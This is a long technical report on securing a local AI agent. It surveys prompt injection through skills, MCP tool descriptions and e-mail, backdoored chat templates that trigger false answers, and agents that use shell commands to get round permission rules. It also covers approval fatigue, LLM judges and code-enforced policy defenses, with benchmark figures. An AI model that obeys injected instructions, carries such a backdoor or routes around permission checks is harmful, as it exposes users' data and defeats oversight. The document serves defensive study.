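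Published counts of bad skills differ largely because the auditors counted different things. In early February 2026, Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and classed 341 as malicious. Most belonged to one campaign that tricked users into installing password-stealing software. Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace that month. It found security flaws of any severity in 1,467, a figure people sometimes quote as a count of malicious skills. Snyk's reviewers confirmed malicious content in 76. Snyk also found that 283 skills, or 7.1%, handled credentials unsafely, for example by having the agent put a password in the prompt, where it could end up in a log.

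Malicious skills made up about 12% of Koi's sample and 2% of Snyk's. A user's chance of installing one may differ from these rates because it depends on which skills people download. OpenClaw's developers have since added malware scanning to the marketplace, in February 2026, but a scanner that looks for harmful code can miss a harmful instruction in plain English.

Before installing a skill, a user should read both its instructions and its scripts, then keep that version until they have checked the next one. Reading the files isn't enough if the skill downloads further instructions when it runs, because its author can change those instructions at any time. It is safer to avoid such skills and to limit what any installed skill can access.

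An agent that writes its own skills can also create a hostile one without a download. In Dash and colleagues' tests, Hermes saved a procedure containing the attacker's step in 58% of cases, and that procedure influenced a later session 62% of the time. Hermes also revises its skills as it uses them, so if the attacker's step causes no error, later versions may keep it and build on it.

### Tool servers

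The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for connecting a harness to tools that run in a separate program. That program, called an MCP server, may run on the laptop or on someone else's computer. The harness gets a list of tools from the server and adds their descriptions to the prompt, alongside those of its own tools.

The server's developer has therefore written part of the prompt before the agent uses any of the tools. A weather tool's description might include an instruction to read a private file first and put its contents in the request. The description can also affect how the model uses other tools, such as the one that sends messages. Many harnesses show the user only a tool's name or a short summary, while the model receives the full text.

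The server can also return a different description after the user has approved the tool. If the harness remembers the approval only by the tool's name, it accepts the new text without asking again. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with a server that first offered a harmless tool, then changed the tool's description so that the agent sent the user's WhatsApp messages to an attacker through a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server.

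A harness can prevent this by storing a hash of each tool's description and parameters when the user approves it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from data, and it changes if even one character of the data changes. If the hash no longer matches, the harness should disable the tool and show the user what has changed. This check takes almost no computation and doesn't depend on the model.

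However, the fingerprint covers only the server's description of a tool, and the code can change while the description stays the same. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that an unofficial MCP server for the e-mail service Postmark had begun copying outgoing messages to an outside address, which its first 15 versions had not done. If a server runs on the laptop, the user can avoid unexpected changes by turning off automatic updates. The operator of a remote server can change its code at any time, so the user has to trust the operator.

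### Templates in downloaded models

GGUF, the usual file format for compressed local models, stores the weights and the chat template in one file. The template is a small program with conditions and loops, typically written in the Jinja2 language. It runs on every request, before the model receives any input. Someone can alter the template without changing the weights, then upload the file under a familiar model name.

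Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, modified a chat template to check the user's request for an ordinary phrase. If the phrase was there, the template inserted a hidden instruction at the start of the system prompt. Otherwise, it produced exactly the same prompt as the original template.

In one test, the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. The average accuracy of 18 models fell from 90% to 15%. These are some of the results:

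| Model | Accuracy with original template | Accuracy with altered template and trigger phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.8% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |

The attack relies on the model following its system prompt, so a better model can be easier to misuse. On AgentDojo, the altered templates made GPT-OSS-20B carry out the attacker's goal in 69% of cases and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model in 61%. Qwen3-8B did so in only 19%, mainly because it focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning. Marking tool results as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the hostile instruction was never in a tool result.

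*BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same kind of attack, so the weakness isn't limited to one team's templates. Fogel and colleagues also got similar results with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. But an altered template should have no effect on models for which Ollama uses a built-in renderer instead of the template.

### What hashes, signatures and inspection can catch

Model developers often publish only the full-size weights, and volunteers make the compressed files that people run at home. Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site, and its security scans didn't flag them. Hugging Face replied that this wasn't a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

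A hash of the whole file shows whether it matches a known copy. This catches a damaged download or a later substitution, but it doesn't help if the attacker published both the file and the hash. It also can't verify a volunteer's compressed file against the developer's original, because compression changes the data.

According to Fogel and colleagues, GGUF files circulate without digital signatures or a record of how they were built. A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It would expose a stranger posing as a trusted publisher, but it wouldn't show that the publisher is honest or checked the template before signing.

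Inspecting the template is more useful against this attack. The template is readable text, unlike the weights, so a user can extract it and compare it line by line with the one in the developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues published a tool that does this. The comparison reveals any added instruction, but it also flags legitimate changes, such as a fix for tool calls, so someone has to read the differences. Automatic scans for suspicious patterns would save that work, but an attacker can disguise the template's code to get past them.

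Hugging Face could also check templates centrally. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on the site in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, so reviewing each template once and recording its hash would be manageable.

A user who runs llama.cpp can skip the comparison by giving the server a template file downloaded from the model's developer to replace the one in the GGUF file. This doesn't protect against changes to the weights. Someone can train a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, and neither a clean template nor a valid signature would reveal it.

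## Permission checks on tool calls: approvals, allowlists and command parsing

The permission gate compares each tool call with a set of rules before the call can change anything on the laptop, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user for approval. A hostile e-mail, a false memory and an altered chat template can all make the model produce the same call, and the check doesn't depend on which one caused it.

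### What the gate controls

The operating system treats the harness as the parent's own program and can't distinguish actions the parent chose from those the model chose. The agent therefore starts with all of the parent's rights, and the gate can only take some of them away.

The permission gate is also part of the program it restricts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, and found that all four check file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. A bug elsewhere in the harness can therefore bypass the gate. An operating system instead enforces file permissions from outside the programs it controls.

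*When Answering Is Administering* (2026) describes Claude Code's rule system, which is typical. Each rule names a tool and, optionally, a pattern that the call's arguments must match. A matching rule allows the call, refuses it or makes the harness ask the user. The permission gate checks refusal rules first, so they override any rule that would allow the same call. If no rule allows or refuses a call, the harness asks the user.

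Rules can apply at several levels:

| Level | Example on the laptop | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | No shell commands | Blocks useful commands too |
| Argument | Messages only to the parent | Doesn't limit what a message contains |
| Path | Edits only in the homework folder | A shell command may reach other files |
| Session | Web pages allowed until the chat ends | Also covers later, unrelated requests |

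Answering a permission prompt can create a rule. In Claude Code, "always allow" adds one either for the session or permanently, in a settings file. A plug-in can also answer prompts, and some tools relay them to a phone or chat. If the parent approves calls through Telegram, anyone who gets into that account can approve them too.

### Asking the user

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes three settings for shell commands. The first determines whether the harness blocks all commands, allows only listed ones, or allows everything. The second determines when it asks the user for approval: never, only for unlisted commands, or every time. The third determines what it does when it needs approval but can't reach the user: refuse the command, run it only if it is listed, or run it anyway. The last option would be a bad choice for an agent that reads mail overnight, because commands that need approval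 would run without it while the user is asleep.

Approval prompts let users stop any action they recognize as harmful. Responding to them takes time and attention, and people soon become inattentive. Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of its prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command.

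Anthropic also tested this directly, through a research vendor that hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting an alternative to approval prompts. The testers also weren't protecting their own files, so careful users at home may do better.

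*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of whether better approval prompts help. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
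| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, although it doubled the time per decision. The benefit of rearranging the facts is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even the best prompt let through almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

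These volunteers did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because every second request was unsafe and they saw only 12. On the laptop, an attack would be one prompt among hundreds of harmless ones, which is closer to Anthropic's test.

The approval gate still adds to the model's own protection, because an attack must get past both to succeed. On AgentDojo, the laptop's model carried out 20.6% of attacks. If each of those triggered an approval prompt and the parent approved 86.4% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, about 18% of all attacks would still succeed. If the parent approved only 24.2%, the rate Hossain and colleagues measured for their best prompt, about 5% would.

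### Standing rules and fewer prompts

Setting rules in advance seems likely to reduce approval fatigue. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this approach on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

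The group with rules received fewer prompts, 10.9 on average, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that judged every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. People who have set a rule may trust whatever gets through it, though the study wasn't designed to test that. Some of the actions were also harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed.

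An "ask" rule postpones the decision. For the homework reminder, the parent could instead allow messages to their own number and refuse all others, with no prompts.

Limiting what commands can reach also makes many prompts unnecessary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in internal use, because commands could run within set limits and the harness prompted the user only when a command needed something outside those limits. A session with 50 prompts would then have 8, well before the point at which Anthropic's testers did worst. The 84% figure comes from programmers at one company, so it may not apply to someone whose agent mostly reads mail.

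The agent can also work on provisional copies, which the user then reviews. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a Linux file system that holds back every change until the user accepts it. It prompts the user beforehand only for access to sensitive paths, because reading a password can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed fewer user interactions, and agents succeeded as often as without it. It can't unsend a message, so the homework reminder would still need a rule for recipients.

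### Why shell commands are hard to allowlist

An allowlist permits only what is on it, while a denylist permits everything except what is on it. Both work well for tools with a narrow purpose. Shell commands are much harder to judge because one line of text can start any program, and the same effect can be written in many ways.

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. In 77, the agent used the shell to get around a rule on another tool, for instance by displaying a file that the harness had refused to let it read with the file tool. In 52, a command filter failed because it checked the command's wording rather than its effect. Blocking the usual deletion command does not stop an agent from deleting files with a search utility or Python's deletion function. The reports show ways that filters fail, but they can't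 be used to estimate the failure rate because they come only from people who had a complaint.

A single line can contain several commands, so the permission check has to split it correctly at every separator and check each part. It also has to look inside wrappers, which are commands that only start another command. OpenClaw looks inside common wrappers, and its documentation says that if it can't safely unwrap one, choosing "always allow" doesn't automatically add a rule.

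Interpreters such as Python and Node are a harder case because they run whatever code they receive, so permission to run one is permission to do almost anything the user can do. A rule that lists only the interpreter's name allows any code passed on the command line or saved in a file, including a file the agent has just written. Build tools have the same problem because they often run scripts that come with a project.

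Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing shell commands. 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed an interpreter, which the company considers equivalent in practice. These users were probably tired of approval prompts, but their rules let an agent that has been refused a command do the same thing through an interpreter such as Python.

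OpenClaw has a setting, strictInlineEval, for people who allowlist interpreters. When it is on, code passed to an interpreter on the command line still needs approval, and choosing "always allow" doesn't automatically save permission for it. The user can still save permission to run a particular script. OpenClaw tries to tie each approval to one exact file and refuses the command if it can't identify that file. But it warns that it can't track everything an interpreter may load, so an approved script could use a second file that the agent changed after the approval.

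Heredocs need a separate rule. A heredoc is a block of text inside a shell command that the shell passes to a program as input. Depending on how the opening marker is quoted, the shell may first run commands embedded in that text. Rapid7 notes that OpenClaw's allowlist check missed these commands before version 2026.4.22, so an unapproved command could run if it was embedded in an approved program's input. OpenClaw now requires approval for every heredoc in allowlist mode, regardless of quoting. This causes some unnecessary prompts, but the check no longer has to parse the text exactly as the shell does.

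A third mechanism, "safe bins", lets simple text filters run without being on the allowlist. They may process only text that another command passes to them, and OpenClaw rejects any call that names a file. According to GitLab's *GHSA-8mf7-vv8w-hjr2* (2026), if a user added an interpreter to the safe bins, a permissive fallback could let it run code from the command line. The bug affected only people who had changed the default safe bins.

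On the laptop, the parent can avoid all of this by turning off the shell. An agent that needs a few fixed operations can have a dedicated tool for each, such as one that converts a document to PDF. The harness then checks a file name instead of a command line.

### When each call is harmless

An agent can cause harm even when the permission check on every tool call gives the correct result. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to copy a configuration file into a new project and later to publish the project. Both requests are reasonable, but the file contains a private key. The researchers saw Claude 4.5 Haiku leak a key this way.

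Hossain and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hostile note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into the report. The approval prompt then shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name.

To catch this, the harness has to record where each file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that does this, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block calls, one agent's share of runs with a harmful effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If code derives rules from the user's request, those rules can use the same kind of record.

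### Read-only tools and reader agents

A read-only profile removes every tool that changes something. This protects files from deletion and adds no runtime overhead, but it limits the agent to answering questions. It doesn't prevent leaks if the agent can also fetch web pages, because the agent can put private text in a web address, and the request sends that text to the site's owner. To block leaks, a profile has to remove the agent's access to either private data or outside connections.

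The parent also can't rely on a command's reputation for being read-only, since even a search utility can delete files. It is safer to build the profile from separate tools for reading and listing files, with no shell.

The reader agent that OpenClaw suggests for untrusted mail applies the same idea. Besides hostile instructions that survive in its summaries, its main weakness is configuration. OpenClaw can give each Gmail message its own session, but according to its documentation, this separates only the conversations. The agent that reads the message keeps its usual tools and file access unless the user restricts them. Agents can also message each other by default, and an empty list of permitted contacts lets any agent message any other. A hijacked reader could send instructions to an agent it was never meant to reach.

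The laptop can use the same 4-billion-parameter model for both roles, so it does not need a second set of weights for the reader. The arrangement would be safer if the reader could return only a date, a subject and a short description of the homework. This would block most hostile instructions, though some could still get through in the description.

### A second model as judge

A judging model can approve or block tool calls in place of the user, based on whether the user's request justifies each call. The best-documented example is Anthropic's auto mode, which gives the judging model only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the decision, and it leaves out tool results because they may contain prompt injections.

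The check has two stages. The first produces a single token, yes or no, and leans toward blocking. Only the calls it blocks go to the second stage, which reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls, 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary calls blocked | Overstepping missed | Leaks missed |
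|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the judge usable. If errors were independent, the first stage alone would block at least one legitimate call in 83% of jobs with 20 calls, compared with 8% for both stages. But adding the second stage also lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

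In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Its 11% miss rate was lower than the 17% on real cases, but the commands in the test were clearly dangerous. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the judges in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks from a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests. Error rates for Claude Code and Qwen Code ranged from 31% to 80%, depending on the judge and the type of action. Judges did better when told explicitly what the user had authorized.

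Anthropic also cites a test by the company Trajectory Labs in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without any permission checks, so the models themselves stopped nearly all of the attempts. A judge on the laptop would have to block far more injections, because the agent it supervises follows injected instructions much more often.

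### Can a laptop run a good enough judge?

None of these studies tested a judge that would fit on the laptop. Anthropic's judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of its March figures, and Qwen Code's ran on Qwen 3.7 Max. Even these large hosted models often misjudge what a user has agreed to, so a 4-billion-parameter model probably can't replace the user in approving tool calls.

Hardware is less of an obstacle to using a judge model than the quality of its decisions. The server can run the judge on the agent's own weights with a different prompt. At 1,000 prompt tokens per second, a 2,000-token check takes about two seconds, so checking 20 calls takes about 40 seconds, plus any time for reasoning. Caching the fixed part of the prompt would shorten this. A judge that never reads the e-mails is harder to hijack than the agent, although a hostile sentence can still reach it inside a call's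 arguments.

A small judge could still be useful if it can only add restrictions. It could block a suspicious call or send it to the parent, but never approve one that the rules would stop. Its mistakes would then cause extra prompts but leave the other protections in place. A hosted judge would make better decisions, but the parent's requests and the text of outgoing messages would go to another company.

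Models can also help write the rules ahead of time. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 label tools by what they could do, such as delete or spend, so that a user's rules would apply to them. In a simulated test, the labels failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. But each tool needs labeling only once, so a user with five tools can do it by hand.

### Bugs in the gate

A permission check can have the right rules and still enforce them incorrectly. For example, it has to resolve a file path before comparing it with the permitted folder. Otherwise, a path that contains `..` or passes through a symbolic link can lead outside that folder. A program may also replace the file after the check but before the tool uses it.

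Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied such bugs in OpenClaw. The project published 602 security advisories between January 31 and May 15, 2026, or nearly six a day. The researchers could recover the vulnerable source code for 446 of them, and sorted these into five categories:

- prompt handling, such as untrusted text entering the system prompt or memory
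- tool and skill execution, such as text from the model becoming part of a shell command
- permission and isolation, such as a file operation that leaves its permitted folder
- network and communication, such as a password in a log
- authentication and authorization, such as a request that nobody checks

The most common type of vulnerability was an authorization bypass, which accounted for 77 of the 446 advisories. Maintainers rated 146 of the advisories high or critical. The total partly reflects how many people were looking for vulnerabilities, so a harness with few advisories isn't necessarily safer.

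The researchers then wrote ClawAudit, a set of rules that search source code for these mistakes. The rules run in two existing scanners: Semgrep, which matches patterns in code, and CodeQL, which queries a database of the program's structure. To test whether the rules could find new bugs, the researchers wrote them using only the 229 advisories from before April 1 and tested them once on the 217 published later. The rules raised the share of later advisories detected from 21.7% to 66.8% with Semgrep and from 13.8% to 75.1% with CodeQL. Detection rates on the older advisories were within four percentage points of these results, so the rules did not work only on the advisories used to write them.

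These figures are generous, because a warning anywhere in a file changed by the fix counted as a detection. The rules found only 37.5% of incomplete denylists with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. The code for such a list looks correct, so noticing a missing entry requires knowing what belongs on the list.

The two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings on the full OpenClaw code from June 2026. Zhang and colleagues checked 25 from each and found 3 real matches in each sample, or 12%. At five minutes per check, going through Semgrep's 3,473 warnings would take about 290 hours. ClawAudit can help a maintainer decide where to look. The parent couldn't use it to find out whether the laptop is safe, but can install the harness's security updates promptly.

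### Permissive defaults

By default, OpenClaw runs commands without approval and outside a sandbox. A user who fills in the sandbox's options but leaves its mode off can easily believe the sandbox is on, but the automatic setting then runs commands directly on the machine that hosts OpenClaw. If that user explicitly requires the sandbox, commands fail instead, which reveals the problem.

The command `openclaw security audit` checks for such contradictions, along with broad permissions, interpreters allowed without strict mode, and exposed network ports. Its automatic repair is deliberately narrow. For example, it tightens file permissions and restricts group chats' access, but doesn't turn on approvals or the sandbox.

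The audit also seems to warn specifically about small models. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) mentions a critical warning for a small model with web access and no sandbox. The article is an AI-written summary of another person's test, and it names two different models for the same setup, so its account of what the agent did isn't reliable evidence.

Other harnesses differ widely. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six, where the two columns on files apply to the built-in file tools:

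| Harness | Changing project files | Files outside the project | Built-in shell rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | About 150 | Opt-in |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks to read, refuses to write | 120 | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | 75 | Opt-in |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks | Refuses | 122 | Opt-in |

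"Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it outside, and a tired user may accept. Some of these defaults have since changed. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan.

Stricter defaults can also backfire if they interrupt too much work. One Cursor user in Zhong and colleagues' collection turned off delete protection to let the agent remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A temporary permission for one folder would have been enough to remove the duplicates.

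OpenClaw's documentation includes a stricter configuration that users can copy. It blocks shell commands and file tools, leaving mainly messaging tools. A programmer would need more than that, but the homework reminder needs only one more tool, to read the inbox.

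## Rules enforced by code, and whether a small model can write them

A permission gate needs different rules for different requests. E-mailing a teacher may be the purpose of one request and a leak in another, and few parents would write new rules each time. In several research systems, the language model writes the rules when the user types the request, before it reads any e-mail, and ordinary code then enforces them.

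At that moment the context holds only the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the parent's words, so someone who can only send e-mail hasn't influenced it. A hidden request in the newsletter may still mislead the model later, but the code blocks any action the earlier rules don't cover.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this code to a reference monitor, a concept from 1970s computer security. A reference monitor has to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Nobody can verify a language model that way, so these systems try to keep the model out of the final check.

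### What the model writes in four systems

CaMeL has the model write a program. For the homework reminder, the program might fetch the school's latest e-mail, extract the due date and send it to the parent. The model that writes the program never sees the e-mail. A second model reads it and returns the date, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against policies people wrote in advance, such as one that forbids sending private text to an address taken from a web page.

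Labels don't catch every leak. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks in their own system, one of which relied on the attacker triggering an error. If a program stops only when a private value is above 100, anyone who sees it stop learns that the value is above 100. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a simpler language, partly because Python relies heavily on errors to control what runs next.

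Progent has the model write a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. One rule might allow messages only to the parent's number. The code blocks any call that no rule allows. After a tool result arrives, the model may propose a new policy, because an e-mail can legitimately reveal that the job needs another tool. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a solver, a program that can prove statements about logical formulas, to test whether

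calls allowed by the new policy ⊆ calls allowed by the old policy.

If this holds, the new policy only removes permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise it adds permissions, and the harness has to ask for approval. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the policies, only 6% of updates added permissions.

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model plan its tool calls as a graph, in which each node is a call and an arrow connects two calls when one needs the other's result. The model leaves unknown arguments blank and fills them in as results arrive. It can add calls that only read data, but none that change anything. An injection could still try to alter a planned call, for instance by replacing the recipient of a payment. IPIGuard therefore tells the model to put any instruction it finds in a tool result into a separate call. The harness never runs that call but tells the model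 that it succeeded, and the model usually continues with the payment the user requested.

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write an expected sequence of tool calls, with a checklist for their arguments. The agent may depart from the sequence to read something. If it departs to change or send something, the model judges whether the call still fits the request. A further step removes instructions that conflict with the request from tool results.

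In their tests with GPT-4o-mini, a fixed sequence alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 30.7% to 2.1%, but it also cut benign utility from 63.6% to 43.2%. Allowing approved departures from the sequence raised utility to 58.5%, though it also raised the attack success rate to 5.4%. Cleaning the tool results as well lowered the attack success rate to 1.4%, with utility at 57.3%.

The other systems' developers also reported good results with hosted models. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, even when the harness accepted every policy update automatically. IPIGuard kept the rate below 1% with GPT-4o-mini. But in each system, the code enforces something that a model wrote, and the laptop's model is much weaker than GPT-4o.

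### The same systems on small models

Xu and colleagues ran all four defenses on AgentDojo with the 15 open-weight models they had tested without defenses. The model running the agent also wrote the program, policy, graph or sequence. They tested each defense against 13,935 attacks, 929 per model. The last row shows CapLite, the researchers' own system, in which the model writes no rules.

| Defense | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Models with a successful attack | Tokens per task |
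|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 15 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 14 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.12% | 13 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.54% | 11 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 3 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 0 | 17,100 |

Every defense stopped most attacks on average, but some combinations of model and defense did worse than the model alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, 33 attacks succeeded without a defense, 38 with Progent and 71 with IPIGuard. DRIFT's record also looks better than it is. No attack got past it on four models, but the agent completed fewer than 10% of its tasks on those models, so it did little that an attacker could exploit.

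The example laptop's model, Qwen3.5-4B, is among the most capable of the small ones. Its results show more clearly what each defense would cost a user:

| Defense on Qwen3.5-4B | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 80.9% | 20.6% | 25,900 |
| Progent | 75.3% | 71.7% | 8.1% | 60,000 |
| IPIGuard | 39.2% | 36.7% | 1.8% | 39,400 |
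| DRIFT | 76.3% | 71.9% | 5.0% | 39,500 |
| CaMeL | 24.7% | 29.6% | 0% | 60,500 |
| CapLite | 36.1% | 35.1% | 0% | 19,600 |

DRIFT is the most attractive compromise here because it preserves most of the agent's usefulness and stops three-quarters of the attacks, but the remaining risk grows with repeated attempts. If each hostile e-mail has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 40%. CaMeL and CapLite stopped every attack, but with either of them the agent failed at most of what its user asked.

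### Failing open and failing closed

A policy, a graph or an expected sequence determines what the agent may do. If a small model writes a rule that allows messages to anyone, the code enforces that rule and lets the agent message an attacker, so the defense fails open. Rules can also be too strict. Progent's policies lowered the agents' benign utility by almost 16 points.

In CaMeL, the agent acts only through a program that the model writes. If the program doesn't run, the agent makes no tool calls, so the defense fails closed. The data-flow policies come from CaMeL's developers, and a badly written program can't loosen them. Only 20 of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on one model, LFM2.5-2.6B.

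The drawback is that many tasks fail. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program. For Granite-4.2-8B, 68% did, because the model returned no code. CaMeL sends errors back to the model for up to ten rounds of repairs, which helps explain why it used the most tokens. In one run, Qwen3-1.7B made 30 model calls and never used a tool.

Choosing a larger model within this range doesn't solve the problem. Under Progent, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% on Qwen3-1.7B to 14.2% on Qwen3-32B. Larger Qwen3 models also carry out more attacks without a defense, and with either model, slightly under half as many attacks succeeded under Progent as without it. In the Gemma-4 family, however, the share of CaMeL runs without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as model size increased. Across all 15 models, Xu and colleagues found no significant link between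 ability and any of these failures, although 15 models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

The developers of the compared systems had anticipated part of this. An and colleagues list IPIGuard's need for a model that plans well as one of its limitations. Li, Liu and colleagues found that Progent's attack success rate rose from 2.2% to 9.4% when GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o, while DRIFT's stayed below 2%. They suggest this is because Progent has the model write a new policy, which is an open-ended task, whereas DRIFT asks it simpler questions, such as whether a tool only reads data. DRIFT did let through fewer attacks than Progent on small models, but on some of them the agent didn't work, even with the simpler questions.

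Progent's result also depends on who approves its updates. Xu and colleagues describe no approval step, so their test probably resembles what Shi and colleagues call the worst case, in which the user accepts every change that widens the policy. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a careful human reviewer reduced attack success to zero. An attentive parent might have stopped some of the 676 attacks, though people approve most of the approval prompts they see.

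Another option is to use a better model for planning. In An and colleagues' tests, IPIGuard completed 35.1% of ordinary tasks when Qwen2.5-7B both wrote the plan and carried it out, and 51.6% when OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the plan instead. Planning used about a fifth of the tokens. The planner sees the request and the tool descriptions but no tool results, so a parent could use a hosted planner and keep the e-mails on the laptop. However, the attack success rate also rose, from 0.2% to 3.7%, perhaps because a more complete plan contains more calls that an attacker can misuse.

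### How CapLite works without model-written rules

CapLite takes its rules from the tools' names and descriptions, using fixed lists of words. It treats a tool as read-only if the first verb in its name and the first verb in its description are both words like "get", "search" or "list". It treats a tool as able to write if either verb is a word like "send", "delete" or "pay". It refuses any tool that fits neither group.

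The code then separates each write tool's authority arguments, which decide whom or what the action affects, from its other arguments. Recipients, amounts, accounts and file identifiers are authority arguments, while message text, dates and fixed options are not. CapLite treats any argument it doesn't recognize as an authority argument, so an unfamiliar name leads to more restrictions.

A request then goes through these stages, which all use the same small model where they need one:

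1. The planner sees only the request and the tool descriptions. It lists up to ten tool calls, copying arguments from the request or leaving a placeholder. The writes on this list are final, and nothing later can add to them or change their order.
2. The reader makes up to ten read-only calls and can adapt them to what it finds.
3. Code collects possible values for each placeholder from the tool results. For an authority argument, it keeps only values that the user stated in the request. The model picks one from the list, or answers that none fits or that it needs to ask. It can't type in a value of its own.
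4. The model writes any free text, such as the body of a message.
5. The mediator, which is ordinary code, checks each write before it runs. If a check fails, the remaining writes don't run either.
6. The model reports back to the user.

The mediator's main condition is that every authority argument a in a write must satisfy

a ∈ G(q), or the user has confirmed a,

where q is the request and G(q) is the set of values stated in it. That set contains the request's e-mail addresses, account numbers, web addresses, dates, quoted phrases and numbers, along with every run of up to eight words. The match has to be exact apart from details such as capital letters and spacing. A request that mentions 100 euros doesn't authorize a payment of 1 euro.

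### A recipient the parent names and one found in an e-mail

Suppose the parent asks the agent to find the homework date in the school's newsletter and e-mail it to anna@example.com. The planner commits one write, a message to that address with the text left blank. The newsletter contains the hidden request to forward the family's mail to a stranger. The reader may try to follow it, but it has no tool that sends anything, and the list of writes is already final. The mediator finds Anna's address in the parent's request and allows the message to be sent.

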